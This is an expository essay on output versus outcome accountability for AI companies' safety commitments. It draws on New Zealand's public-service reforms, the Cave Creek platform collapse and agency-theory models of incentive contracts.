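# Output and Outcome Accountability for AI Safety Commitments

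## Inputs, outputs, outcomes and what accountability means

Output accountability makes an organisation answer for what it does and delivers, such as the reports it publishes or the inspections it carries out, while outcome accountability makes it answer for what happens as a result, such as whether fewer people get hurt. The distinction has been used longest in public administration. New Zealand rebuilt its public service around it from the late 1980s, and other governments ran related systems of targets and payment by results, which left a long record of how people behave under each kind of accountability. More recently, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made many promises about safety. Anyone who wants to hold them to those promises faces the same choice, with much less experience to go on.

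### The chain from input to outcome

Evaluators of public programmes and foreign aid treat organised work as a chain of causes, with a name for each link. Suppose a company wants to stop criminals from using its AI model. It hires twelve people to do adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which means attacking the model on purpose to find its flaws before somebody hostile does. The staff are an input, along with money, computing power and whatever else goes into the work. Over two months the testers try 4,000 attacks, and 60 of them get the model to produce instructions it should have refused to give. The testing is the activity, the work that turns inputs into something deliverable. The company then publishes a report on the tests and releases a new version of the model with the 60 flaws fixed. The report and the fixes are outputs, which are goods or services that the organisation itself produces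 and that others can see it has delivered.

The outputs now begin to have effects outside the company. Criminals who try this kind of attack find that it no longer works. This is an intermediate outcome, an effect of the outputs that leads toward the intended effect. The company wants, or has promised to want, people to come to no harm. That effect on the world is the outcome, and it is the reason for producing the outputs.

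The vocabulary is not fully settled. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) uses the same chain but calls the short-term and medium-term effects of outputs "outcomes" and the ultimate effects "impacts". An OECD outcome is therefore roughly an intermediate outcome. The glossary also notes that outputs are within the control of the team doing the work and attributable to it, but has no such note for outcomes. Control and attribution are probably the most useful test for telling the two apart. Even so, the OECD allows outputs to include changes in people's knowledge or skills, which many evaluators would call outcomes. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for people who monitor development projects, offers "no universal solution" and advises them to settle the question case by case.

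What does change along the chain, whatever the labels, is how much anyone can see and how many other causes are at work.

| Link in the example | Who can observe it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers hired (input) | The company, and an auditor with access to its books | Very little |
| Attacks tried (activity) | The company, from its logs | Very little |
| Report published (output) | Anyone | Very little |
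| Flaws fixed (output) | The company, and outsiders who can rerun the attacks | Later changes to the model, also the company's doing |
| Attacks fail in real use (intermediate outcome) | The company, for the attempts it detects | The skill and number of attackers, and new methods of attack |
| People come to no harm (outcome) | Nobody directly | Rival models, policing, the victims' own defences, luck |

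Results are much harder to measure after the fixes. A company can count the attacks that its monitoring catches, but an attack that succeeds unnoticed looks like an ordinary conversation in the logs. Prevented harms, the last link in the chain, can't be counted at all because they leave no record. To credit the testing with preventing a harm, somebody has to work out the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the testing, which nobody can observe.

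Other causes also affect outcomes. Suppose fraud committed with AI falls by a third in the year after the new version comes out. The fixes may have worked, or the police may have broken up a large gang, or banks may have got better at spotting the fraud. Evaluators call such other causes "alternative explanations", which the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* defines as plausible reasons for a change other than the programme under study. Criminals might also move to a rival's model, so that the company's own figures look excellent while there are as many victims as before. Attribution means establishing how much of an outcome an organisation's actions caused. On the OECD's definition, the organisation need not be the only cause, so a company could in principle answer for its share of an outcome, but someone would have to estimate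 that share.

The step from each link to the next also rests on an assumption, which in the OECD's sense is an untested condition that must hold for the one to lead to the other. In the example, the step from fixed flaws to failed attacks assumes that real criminals use roughly the methods the twelve testers thought of. If they don't, the company can have an exemplary testing programme that protects nobody. Older OECD working definitions use "efficiency" for getting from inputs to outputs and "effectiveness" for getting from outputs to outcomes.

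### Three borderline cases

A model's score on a safety test measures the quality of an output, though it can seem like an outcome because the company cannot simply decide what it will be. A score of 98% of harmful requests refused, for example, describes the product, as a crash-test rating describes a car, and nobody outside the laboratory is yet any safer or less safe because of it. The score is evidence about the intermediate outcome only as far as the test resembles what attackers really do. The OECD glossary notes more generally that an indicator is always approximate and needs interpretation even when the measurement is accurate.

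A patched flaw is an output if "patched" means that the company has released a change, and an intermediate outcome if it means that attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. These two meanings are often nearly equivalent in ordinary software, but they can differ widely in a language model, where a fix that blocks one wording of a request may leave another open.

"Risk kept below a threshold" is hard to classify as an output or an outcome. The phrase comes from promises like those in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), where companies undertook to set limits on severe risks and stay under them. Risk is a fact about the world, as an outcome is, but it is a probability of harm, and nobody can observe a probability. A year without a disaster fits a yearly risk of one in a thousand, but it also fits one in ten quite well. The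 Seoul text allows companies to define a threshold by what a model can do or by an estimate of risk, among other things, and to go ahead if they themselves assess that the remaining risk is below it. Keeping to a limit on what a model can do is an output, because the limit applies to the product. A limit on expected harm is worded as an outcome, but outsiders can examine only the company's assessment, which is also an output.

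A commitment's label does not reliably show whether it is about outcomes. The Seoul text groups its commitments under three headings called "Outcomes", but the first, that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", describes activities.

### What it means to be accountable

Accountability is a relationship in which one party, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. Bovens set out this definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the standard academic treatment, wanting a test strict enough to show whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable at all. To find out whether accountability exists in a given case, one can ask who answers, to whom, for what, and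 with what consequence.

Scholars have argued over whether that last element belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences need not be fines. Ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish but still get people redress, and bad publicity can end a career. The obligation need not come from a law either, since an actor can impose it on itself, as organisations do when they volunteer for an audit. Most AI safety commitments are voluntary, and they can create accountability in Bovens's sense if a particular body can question the company about them and a bad answer may have consequences.

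People often say transparency, responsibility or liability when they mean accountability. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of large language models, ranks accountability among the most imprecisely used ideas in AI governance. Transparency is openness about what one does. The company with the twelve testers is transparent once it publishes its report, but if no forum has the standing to ask why it tried 4,000 attacks and not 40,000, it isn't yet accountable for the testing. Responsibility is a wider and more personal duty to see that things go well, including things that nobody wrote down. In *The Spirit of Reform*, a review of New Zealand's public service, Schick (1996) warned that managers who answer for a list of tasks may stop feeling responsible for anything missing from it. Liability is legal responsibility, backed by penalties or damages. *Establishing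 and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as one part of accountability, which seems right, since a court is one of several kinds of forum.

Not everyone separates these terms. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that the public administration scholar Koppell treats transparency, liability, responsibility, controllability and responsiveness as dimensions of accountability. Bovens objects on practical grounds that a concept containing all five makes it very hard to establish whether anybody is accountable, because each is a large, vague idea that needs its own definition and scale.

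The chain from input to outcome bears on the "for what" part of the test. Bovens leaves this part open, since an actor may have to account for its tasks, its procedures or its outcomes. The OECD defines accountability as the obligation to show that work followed agreed rules and standards, *or* to report fairly and accurately on results. Those are very different things to ask of an AI company. Reporting on an outcome is also a lighter duty than answering for it, because a company could publish every known case of harm involving its model without accepting blame for any of them.

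### Who has promised what, and the question it raises

AI safety commitments take several forms. Some are voluntary pledges to a government. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that the government had announced no means of enforcing it. Other commitments are declarations from summits and similar meetings. Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which a French safety group criticised for lacking enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). In December 2026 several developers signed ten "Dumfries House Principles"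 in Britain, but LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that it is unclear whether these are binding.

Companies also publish their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks, for how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the idea as letting companies design their own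 safety practices while public bodies check their claims.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the newest of these promises, which the six White House signatories have agreed to carry out by the end of January 2027. They will form a safety team and hire an outside auditor, which are inputs. They will announce a roadmap for technical controls and adopt minimum internal standards, which are outputs. They will also aim to hold a meeting of a board committee, which is an activity. None of these commitments is an outcome, and there is no set date for the auditors to finish. It is clear who is accountable, and fairly clear for what, but LaCasse could find no known consequence for a company that misses the deadlines.

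Whether that is a fault depends on which parts of the chain from inputs to outcomes a company should be accountable for. If it is accountable only for inputs and outputs, it can keep every promise while people come to harm. If it is also accountable for outcomes, it may be blamed or credited for things it did not cause.

Governments faced this problem decades earlier, when they adopted what scholars call New Public Management. *A Public Management for All Seasons?* (Hood, 1991) uses this admittedly loose name for a set of ideas that dominated public service reform in many rich countries from the late 1970s. Managers were to get more freedom to run their organisations. In return they would work to explicit targets, often under contract and in competition with others, and their money and rewards would depend on measured performance. Hood traced the ideas to two sometimes conflicting sources,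 an economics of incentives and contracts and a faith in professional, business-style management. Critics replied that the reforms changed little except the language, or that they damaged public services without making them cheaper. The movement's slogan was results over procedures, but "results" can mean outputs or outcomes, and a government that wanted to write the idea into contracts had to choose. New Zealand, where Hood found the most coherent version of the doctrine, chose outputs. Ministers bought them from departments at a negotiated price, and Schick called them the linchpin of the whole accountability system.

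## How New Zealand separated outputs from outcomes

Before the reforms, New Zealand's Parliament voted money for inputs. A central agency, the State Services Commission, employed every public servant and largely decided what mix of skills each department could have. A rulebook called the Treasury Instructions required approval for quite small items of spending. A manager whose department did badly could fairly reply that someone else had chosen the staff and the budget.

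*The New Zealand Reforms* (McKinlay, 2000), an account written for officials in Hong Kong, traces the reforms to the Treasury, which complained in 1984 that most departments had no clearly defined goals. Treasury officials drew on agency theory, the branch of economics about people who act on behalf of others. An agent, here a public manager, knows more about the work than the principal, here a minister or a taxpayer, and the theory assumes that the agent will exploit this advantage unless something prevents it. Their answer was to give managers control of their inputs, so that managers could no longer blame a lack of control for failing to deliver, and then to hold them to a contract for what they delivered.

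### How ministers bought outputs

The State Sector Act 1988 gave managers that control. The head of each department became a chief executive on a fixed-term contract who could hire staff and set their employment terms, and the minister could not interfere in decisions about individual employees. In return, the Public Finance Act 1989 wrote the distinction between outputs and outcomes into law. Chief executives would answer only for outputs, and ministers for outcomes, on the ground that managers should not answer for what they cannot fully control.

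Suppose a minister wants fewer people to depend on welfare benefits, which is an outcome. The minister decides which services, or outputs, might help, such as processing claims or giving policy advice, and asks Parliament for the money to buy them. Parliament votes the money by output class, meaning a group of similar outputs, and the department can spend it on any inputs as long as it produces those outputs. The minister and the chief executive also sign a purchase agreement, which lists the year's outputs and specifies their quantity, quality, timeliness and cost.

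Schick visited a welfare office in Auckland whose timeliness targets were to meet each client within ten minutes of arrival and settle each claim within a day. The chief executive reports to the minister, usually every quarter, and explains any shortfall. The department's annual report, which includes audited statements, compares what it delivered with what it had forecast, but nobody has to show that fewer people depend on benefits.

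Purchase agreements began in the 1993/94 financial year after a working party of officials recommended them; neither Act provided for them. Some ministers acted like buyers, hiring advisers and bargaining hard, but most often the chief executive drafted the agreement and the minister added a few items of particular interest. Schick doubted that modelling the relationship on a market was worth the cost in the usual case, where the government owned the department and the department had no competitor.

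### What the system improved and what it cost

The State Services Commission and the Treasury, which had run the reforms, brought in Schick from abroad to write the 1996 review. He drew on discussions with more than 100 chief executives, senior managers and other observers, hardly any of whom wanted to go back to central control. Managers had moved to cheaper offices, bought better computers and removed layers of supervision. The Auckland welfare office had set its one-day target for deciding claims, which had often taken weeks. Within about eighteen months, departments had switched to accrual accounting, which records costs when a department incurs them and so includes wear and tear on buildings and equipment. Auditors had seldom found fault with the accounts, and Schick called financial reporting one of the major successes.

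The figures on efficiency are more mixed than the interviews. The Treasury studied four departments and found that the average cost per unit of output had fallen by 10 to 20 percent over four years in one of them. Two others had taken on much more work with only modest budget increases, and the fourth showed no significant change. Some managers put the gain at 10 percent or more *a year*, but the reforms had given these managers more power, and Schick suspected that negotiating and monitoring the agreements had used up part of the savings. Four departments are too few to settle whether efficiency improved, but McKinlay, who is much more critical of the system, also has no doubt that it did.

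The reformers had removed controls on inputs, but similar controls tended to reappear on outputs. An official review in 1991, the Logan Review, counted 56 separate appropriations (sums that Parliament votes for a stated purpose) in 1988/89 and 774 three years later. It recommended a reduction, but the table in Schick's appendix still adds up to 771 for 1995/96. In the budget for research and science, the largest output class held about $258 million and the smallest $2,000. Part of the growth came from separating what departments supplied from what other bodies supplied, and part from a wish to ensure that money for a particular activity was spent on it. Much the same wish had been behind the old input controls, and the effects were similar, as managers who could not move money between small classes learned to get around the rules.

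Departments learned to spend their whole budgets because unspent money went back to the government. One chief executive told Schick that the department paid any leftover money to its managers as bonuses, reasoning that if it had met its output targets, the surplus must be due to their good performance.

Purchase agreements changed how managers worked during the year. Many kept checklists that marked each item as completed, in progress or not yet started, and by the end of the year most chief executives could report that they had done nearly everything. Such checklists are appealing because they make it easier to see whether a government did what it promised. But some managers already seemed to Schick to disown whatever was not on the list. Managers in every country miss duties, usually because they are unsure what they answer for, but Schick observed that in New Zealand they sometimes missed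 them because they knew precisely what they answered for.

Schick contrasted this kind of accountability, which works impersonally through contracts and reports, with the responsibility that comes from a manager's own professional ethic. A manager can be fully accountable and still ignore a danger that nobody thought to list. Schick did not believe that longer lists would help, since they would produce more of the same behaviour. Schick also did not want to rely on responsibility alone, because the old public service would not have needed an overhaul if that had been enough. Schick proposed drawing less sharp lines between buyers and suppliers and between outputs and outcomes. The idea is attractive but vague, and it is hard to say how a minister would judge whether a chief executive was following it.

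McKinlay adds the more worrying possibility that a system of contracts designed for self-interested officials might make officials self-interested. Most government outputs have no private equivalent to compare them with, so ministers can't measure them well and have to rely on the integrity of the people who produce them.

### Purchase against ownership

The government had two interests in each department. As purchaser, it wanted this year's outputs at a good price. As owner, it wanted the department to still be able to do its job in five or ten years, which depends on trained staff, working computer systems and the ability to notice when something is going wrong. The reformers covered outputs in a purchase agreement and the health of the department in a separate performance agreement between the minister and the chief executive.

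The purchase agreement carried more weight than the performance agreement. It was detailed and had money attached, while the ownership part of the performance agreement was largely a standard annex. Schick thought the annual bargaining over outputs drew attention away from ownership. The Treasury also gave officials little help in judging the owner's interest, writing in a 1990 memo that this interest was mainly in satisfactory financial performance.

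According to McKinlay, the imbalance discouraged departments from training staff. Apart from capital injections, a department's money came from the price of its outputs. Ministers were trying to hold spending down and assumed that a well-run department could raise its productivity by about 3 percent a year, though McKinlay found no empirical support for this. A department that had to produce the same outputs for less money each year could cut spending that did not affect that year's outputs, most obviously staff training. Departments began to hire experienced people from one another instead of training graduates. This benefited each department but added nothing to the skills of the public service as a whole. Under the old system, the State Services Commission had kept a separate training budget that was protected from such pressures.

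In 1998 the Commission reported low morale and high stress in a number of departments, and gave under-investment in skills and technology as one possible reason. A year later the minister in charge of the public service told it to pay more attention to ownership. Neither the report nor the instruction establishes how much capacity departments had lost, and McKinlay concedes that the right amount to invest is very hard to work out. That difficulty is probably why the purchaser's interest prevailed. A missed output is noticed within the year, but a department that has stopped training people can deliver all its agreed outputs for several years before anyone sees a problem.

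### Nobody had to answer for outcomes

Under the 1989 Act, ministers were supposed to answer to Parliament for outcomes. The Auditor-General, who audits the government on Parliament's behalf, thought it right that chief executives should answer only for outputs. But he warned the committee considering the bill that it did not require ministers to report on outcomes, which he called "a significant omission" in an otherwise well-built set of provisions. The Treasury had proposed in 1988 that each minister present Parliament with a short annual report alongside the department's. Parliament passed the Act without any such requirement. On outcomes, it required only that the budget documents state the link between each class of outputs and the outcomes the government wanted.

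Officials expected ministers to take a close interest in these statements, but according to McKinlay, officials usually wrote them themselves, without much analysis. The officials concluded that ministers didn't care about the statements because they were buried too deeply in the detail. So in 1994 an amendment moved them to the front of each minister's budget request, as a statement from the minister to Parliament, but this did not work either.

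McKinlay argues that the reformers misjudged what ministers want. Politicians gain by taking credit for what goes well and avoiding blame for what goes badly, whether or not government action contributed to either. A minister who names an outcome in advance gives up much of that freedom. If unemployment does not fall to the stated level, blaming the world economy afterwards will not help. The reformers had applied a theory of self-interest very strictly to officials, but relied on ministers to volunteer for an obligation that was plainly against their own interest.

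The government also tried another way to connect outputs to outcomes. In 1993 it published a long-term vision called *Path to 2010*, then drew up nine Strategic Result Areas, broad statements of what it wanted to achieve over the next few years. Each department set Key Result Areas to show what it would contribute, with milestones that others could check. The customs department, for example, undertook to collect taxes more efficiently as part of the Strategic Result Area "Enterprise and Innovation". Departments soon had more than 200 Key Result Areas, and central officials identified at least 45 that contributed to "Enterprise and Innovation" alone.

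Assessments of this scheme differ. Schick reported in 1996 that ministers and managers liked it and that it had influenced budgets. In 2000, McKinlay called it ineffectual because its strategic goals were so general that a department could simply assert that its work contributed to them. Both could be right, because the scheme seems to have helped the government tell departments what mattered to it but did not show whether anything in the country had changed as a result. Schick also noticed that the strategic areas tried to describe outcomes while the departmental ones mostly resembled outputs, so the gap between outputs and outcomes remained, now between the two sets of areas.

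Ten years after the Act, *The Accountability of Executive Government to Parliament* (Office of the Auditor-General, 1999) found that Parliament was getting reasonably good financial information, especially about the outputs that ministers bought. But Parliament needed much better information about outcomes, and it received little or nothing on departments' capability or risk management. McKinlay's summary of the report adds that the outcome statements were vague, that nobody had to measure actual outcomes, and that departments commonly claimed links between outputs and outcomes without evidence. An outside review for the Treasury in the same year warned that the system might be fairly efficient at producing outputs but could be producing the wrong ones.

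The Auditor-General was still raising these complaints in *Letter to the Officers of Parliament Committee about accountability concerns* (Ryan, 2022), which urged that Parliament and the public be able to see how spending decisions relate to long-term outcomes. Output reporting, previously the strong half of the system, seems to have weakened too. A later working paper, *Message in a Bottle*, found very little in departments' annual reports about the cost, quantity and quality of what they delivered. Parliament has since returned to the subject through a committee inquiry into performance reporting and public accountability. Charity Data's *Finance and Expenditure* lists the inquiry's final report, dated 22 May 2026.

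### The Cave Creek platform

On 28 April 1995 a viewing platform at Cave Creek, on the west coast of the South Island, tore away from its supports and fell about 30 metres into a chasm. The eighteen people who fell with it were a group of students on a field trip and the manager of the local field centre. Fourteen of them died. The platform belonged to the Department of Conservation, which managed more than a quarter of the country's land.

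*Cave Creek* (Tyson 2004), a teaching case for public managers, describes how the department built the platform. An employee who had trained as a motor mechanic drew the plans, and no qualified engineer worked on the design. In April 1993 four employees, none of them a qualified builder, put up the platform without any plans on site, and they later disagreed about which of them had been in charge. The platform stuck out over the drop, so it needed a heavy counterweight joined to it with steel. A year later one of the four came back to pour the concrete, but nobody had told him to use steel, and by then the steel had disappeared from the store.

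The department never obtained the building consent that the law required. A sign limiting the load to five people arrived while the man who had ordered it was on holiday, and it stayed in a workshop. The day before the collapse, another employee saw the platform flex under a group of students and persuaded the new field centre manager, who died in the collapse, to come and look at it.

A Commission of Inquiry under a judge, Graeme Noble, reported in November 1995. It found that the immediate cause was a failure to follow sound building practice, and it listed six secondary causes, including the lack of an engineer, a building consent and an adequate inspection system. Noble saw an underlying failure of the whole system in a department that had too little money and keen staff who would take on any task. The people involved did not know what standards to meet because the department had not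 set any. Noble wrote that such a tragedy was "almost bound to happen". He declined to blame any individual, but he remarked that the department's senior people did not seem to understand accountability in personal terms, and he thought that future failures should bring a real penalty.

The State Services Commission then ordered its own review of the department and its chief executive, Bill Mansfield. Morris, Collins and Fleming (1995), in *Review of the Department of Conservation*, found that the department's financial management and business planning were generally working well, but that it had no consistent way of analysing risk across its regions. In some regions, project reports covered quantity well but contained little or nothing on quality. The department also had a large backlog of training, and the reviewers doubted that it could release staff from their "output work" to catch up.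 They nonetheless endorsed the Commission's assessment that over five years Mansfield had met or exceeded the expectations of an able and competent chief executive.

Morris and colleagues disagreed with Noble about the cause. They denied that a lack of funding for the project contributed to the collapse or that it reflected a general weakness in the department's systems. They argued that it probably would not have happened if staff had used the existing procedures as intended. They were better placed than Noble to judge the department as a whole, because they had visited six of the fourteen regions, while his terms of reference confined him to the platform. But they did their fieldwork in two weeks, for the body that employed Mansfield and had given him the ratings they were checking. Their confidence in the systems is also hard to reconcile with their own finding that nobody could be sure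 each region had considered all the risks.

The evidence from the two inquiries can be read as showing that output contracting contributed or that it didn't, though neither inquiry set out to judge it. The main evidence that it contributed is what the department's overseers focused on. When Mansfield took over in 1990, the Treasury, the Audit Office and the Commission were all worried about the department's financial systems, and he fixed those first. Training and risk analysis, which were matters of ownership, came later.

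Tyson reports that the department's funding also fell by 18 percent in real terms between 1987–88 and 1995–96, while its duties grew. Mansfield warned his minister about this but kept the quantity of outputs in the purchase agreement roughly the same. A department that promises the same quantity for less money has to save somewhere, and a drop in quality is harder to see than a drop in quantity. The local manager was also anxious to finish as much of the work as possible before the financial year ended in June 1993, which was one reason for relying on staff volunteers.

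Several facts weigh against blaming the reforms for the collapse. The department dated from 1987, before either Act, and Noble thought it "malformed at birth" because it had not taken over good systems from the agencies it replaced. It also had three chief executives and three ministers in its first three years. The four employees built the platform in April 1993, some months before the first purchase agreements took effect, so those agreements cannot explain how they built it. The rush to spend money before year-end is common wherever budgets are annual. Other regions worked under the same contracts, and Morris and colleagues found that some handled projects and risk very well. Mansfield, who had good reason to blame the budget, told the inquiry that underfunding had not caused this collapse.

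Output contracting probably had little to do with how the platform became unsafe. It may have had more to do with why the department failed to discover the problem over the next two years, when the purchase agreements were in force and inspection and training had to compete with the work those agreements listed. This second link is an inference, because nobody has shown that the department gave up a particular inspection to deliver a particular output.

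The department's version of the output left out an engineer's approval, a building consent and a load sign, though anybody could have checked for all three. A platform with all three would still have been an output, so the trouble was not simply that the department answered for outputs.

No one was dismissed over the collapse, though the regional head and some others closely involved resigned soon after the inquiry. Mansfield visited each bereaved family to apologise and considered resigning. Noble found that the department had acted unlawfully, but the government was exempt from prosecution under both the building and workplace safety Acts. He recommended ending that exemption. Morris and colleagues could not determine who would be accountable if a chief executive signed a purchase agreement that the department could not fulfil to the proper standard with the money available, and something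 then went wrong. They asked the State Services Commissioner to find out.

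## The case for judging people by what they control

New Zealand's reformers did not stop at outputs because they thought outputs mattered more than outcomes. They wanted something for which a manager could fairly answer. Schick had doubts about the system they built, but he stated the reasoning behind it clearly, and it breaks down into four premises:

1. People should answer only for what they control.
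2. Managers control their outputs.
3. Outcomes have many causes, some of them beyond any manager's control.
4. Making managers answer for results they do not control weakens accountability.

If all four are true, managers should answer for outputs and somebody else should answer for outcomes. Schick's version of the argument rests mostly on attribution, which is usually fairly simple for outputs and often hard for outcomes. A system based on outcomes would therefore be "purporting to make managers responsible for results they do not control". Managers could then say that poor outcomes were outside their control, and because this will often be true, the excuse would protect bad managers as well as good ones.

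The argument carries over to AI companies with little change, since a company controls its own testing but not the criminals.

### Objections to the premises

Managers control their outputs less than the argument assumes. The welfare office in Auckland could not control how many people came in, so its record on settling claims within a day depended partly on the state of the economy. A manager who does fully control a number can improve it without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, an AI company can raise its score on a published safety test by training the model on the test's questions. For some jobs, it is not clear what the output is. Gregory (2000), in *Getting better but feeling worse*, doubted that a "production" model suited social work or probation. It is easy to count whether a probation officer holds every scheduled meeting, but a meeting's value depends on what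 happens during it.

Outcomes have many causes. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that police work could affect crime and disorder in a big city only partly, if at all. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) argues that one cannot assume the police are at fault if robberies go up, and that they should not automatically get the credit if robberies go down. Wilson proposed judging the police by smaller outcomes rather than by arrests or response times, which may have no connection with how safe anyone is. The police would pick one neighbourhood and one problem in it, such as a bar with frequent brawls or a park where people get mugged, and count incidents or survey residents before and after doing something about it.

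Fewer other causes are at work in one park over a few months than in a whole city over a year. Some muggers will move to another park, but Wilson thought the evidence showed that a substantial part of the crime does not move. *All the King's Horses and All the King's Men* (Gregory, 2003) reports that New Zealand's State Services Commissioner took a related view in 2001. The Commissioner wanted contracts to state intermediate outcomes, which would link to the government's goals and let people judge whether the outputs were working. For an AI company, an intermediate outcome might be how often outsiders can still misuse the released model, which is much more directly tied to the company's work than the national fraud figures are.

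Sharp accountability for part of a job can mean that nobody answers for the rest. The claim that answering for uncontrolled results weakens accountability leaves out this risk. New Zealand's ministers, for example, did not take up the part that the law had left to them. Gregory called the separation of outputs from outcomes in the 1989 Act probably "the purest statutory prescription for goal displacement" in any Western democracy. Goal displacement is the sociologists' term for means turning into ends. He gave no particular examples, so his charge is about the incentives the Act created, not measured harm. He thought that better research and investigative staff for parliamentary committees might do more for accountability than further indicators would, and he did not propose simply measuring outcomes instead.

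### What an uncontrolled result reveals about effort

The idea that people should answer only for what they control sounds like ordinary fairness, and accountants call it the controllability principle. The most important argument against it comes from the economist Bengt Holmström and belongs to agency theory, on which New Zealand's Treasury also drew. In agency theory, the principal can't see how hard the agent is working and has to reward something visible instead. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) proved that adding another piece of evidence to the contract helps if, and only if, it contains information about effort that the existing evidence lacks. This result, called the informativeness principle, holds however noisy the new evidence is.

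Call the existing evidence x, the new evidence y and the agent's effort a. The new evidence is worthless exactly when the probability of seeing both splits into two factors:

p(x, y | a) = p(x | a) · p(y | x)

Effort appears only in the first factor, so once the principal knows x, they learn nothing more about a from y. If the probability does not split in this way, y is worth using. This is true even when y is very noisy, because a small enough stake on y improves the incentive while adding almost no risk for the agent.

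Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort lengthens the time before a machine breaks down. The machine can also fail because of a component he doesn't control. If nobody can tell which part failed, the best contract still pays him according to how long the machine ran, even though that depends partly on luck. When the cause is known, the contract should pay him more for the same running time if the component outside his control failed. His control matters in both cases, but only because it affects how much the breakdown shows about his effort.

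Holmström also applied the reasoning to insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take. The best policy then has a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss contains no information about the precautions. By analogy, a fixed penalty for an AI safety incident, regardless of the damage, would be right only if the company's precautions affected nothing but the chance of an incident. A company can often also limit the damage by noticing the incident quickly and shutting off access, so the amount of damage usually gives some information about its precautions too.

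Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), reinterpreted the controllability principle to mean that pay should depend on the most informative measure available. This can include things the agent doesn't control, such as the results of others in the same position. If fraud committed with one company's model falls by a third, that is much less impressive if fraud committed with every rival's model also fell by a third. The company doesn't control its rivals' figures, but the comparison makes the judgement of its own work fairer. Holmström warned that ranking people who work together can discourage them from cooperating, which could be a real problem if AI companies need to share what they learn about attacks.

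The principle has limits, some of which Holmström pointed out in 1979. It doesn't show how valuable a signal is, and collecting the signal costs money. It can also fail if, for administrative reasons, the parties consider only simple contracts. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) found another limit, which applies to agents whose pay cannot fall below zero. If such an agent earns nothing until results pass a high threshold, they can pass it only with good luck, and a more precise measure may then weaken their incentive to work.

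Using an outcome as evidence about someone's work is also different from blaming them for it. The agent in Holmström's model accepts the contract in advance and is paid enough to make the risk worth taking. A manager who loses a job over an outcome that was mostly luck may not have agreed to that risk or been paid for it. The informativeness principle is a strong reason to consider outcomes when judging someone's work, but it doesn't establish that people deserve to suffer for them.

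### Weighing distortion against noise

Holmström's 1979 model has only one kind of effort, so it cannot show what happens when a measure rewards the wrong kind. George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) addresses that problem, and Budde's *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006) gives a compact version of the mathematics.

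Suppose the manager of a company's safety testers divides effort between two tasks, putting a₁ into running the standard attacks and writing up the results, and a₂ into looking for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

- The true value of the work is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are what a unit of each task is worth.
- The measure is g·a + ε, where g₁ and g₂ are how far a unit of each task moves the measure. The term ε is luck, which averages zero and has variance σ².
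- The manager receives a fixed sum plus b times the measure, so b is the reward rate.
- Effort costs the manager ½(a₁² + a₂²).
- The manager dislikes risk to a degree r, so the uncertainty in the reward costs the manager ½rb²σ².

The manager puts more effort into each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. The next unit of a₁ costs a₁ and earns bg₁, so the manager chooses a₁ = bg₁ and, likewise, a₂ = bg₂. The manager therefore divides effort according to how much the measure rewards each task, and the true values f₁ and f₂ have no effect on the choice.

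The surplus is the true value minus the costs of effort and risk. The reward itself drops out, because one party gains what the other pays. Putting in the manager's choices gives:

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(|g|² + rσ²)

Here |g|² means g₁² + g₂². The slope of this expression with respect to b is f·g − b(|g|² + rσ²), and setting it to zero gives the best reward rate:

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

With that rate, the surplus is:

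(f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rσ²))

Suppose a unit of effort spent searching for new attacks is worth twice as much as a unit spent on standard testing, so that f = (1, 2). A count of published test results is an output measure that responds only to standard testing and is not affected by luck, so g = (1, 0) and σ² = 0. The best reward rate is then 1 and the surplus is 0.5, but the manager spends no effort searching for new attacks.

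An outcome measure, such as an estimate of the harm avoided, responds to both tasks in the right proportion, so g = (1, 2), but luck also affects it. Its surplus is 25/(2(5 + rσ²)). Without noise, the surplus is 2.5, the maximum possible, and it falls to 0.5 when rσ² reaches 20. Beyond that point, the count of test results becomes the better measure.

| rσ² | Output measure alone | Outcome measure alone | Both together |
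|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

A value of 20 is a lot of noise. If r is 1, the standard deviation of the luck is about 4.5, while ideal effort on both tasks would raise the measure by only 5. Budde's way of splitting up the surplus helps explain why the output measure does so badly. The surplus is the best possible surplus multiplied by two fractions, the first for how well the measure matches the true value and the second for how free it is of noise. For the count of test results, the second fraction is 1 but the first is only 0.2. The outcome measure's first fraction is 1, so it does worse than the count only when noise pushes its second fraction below 0.2.

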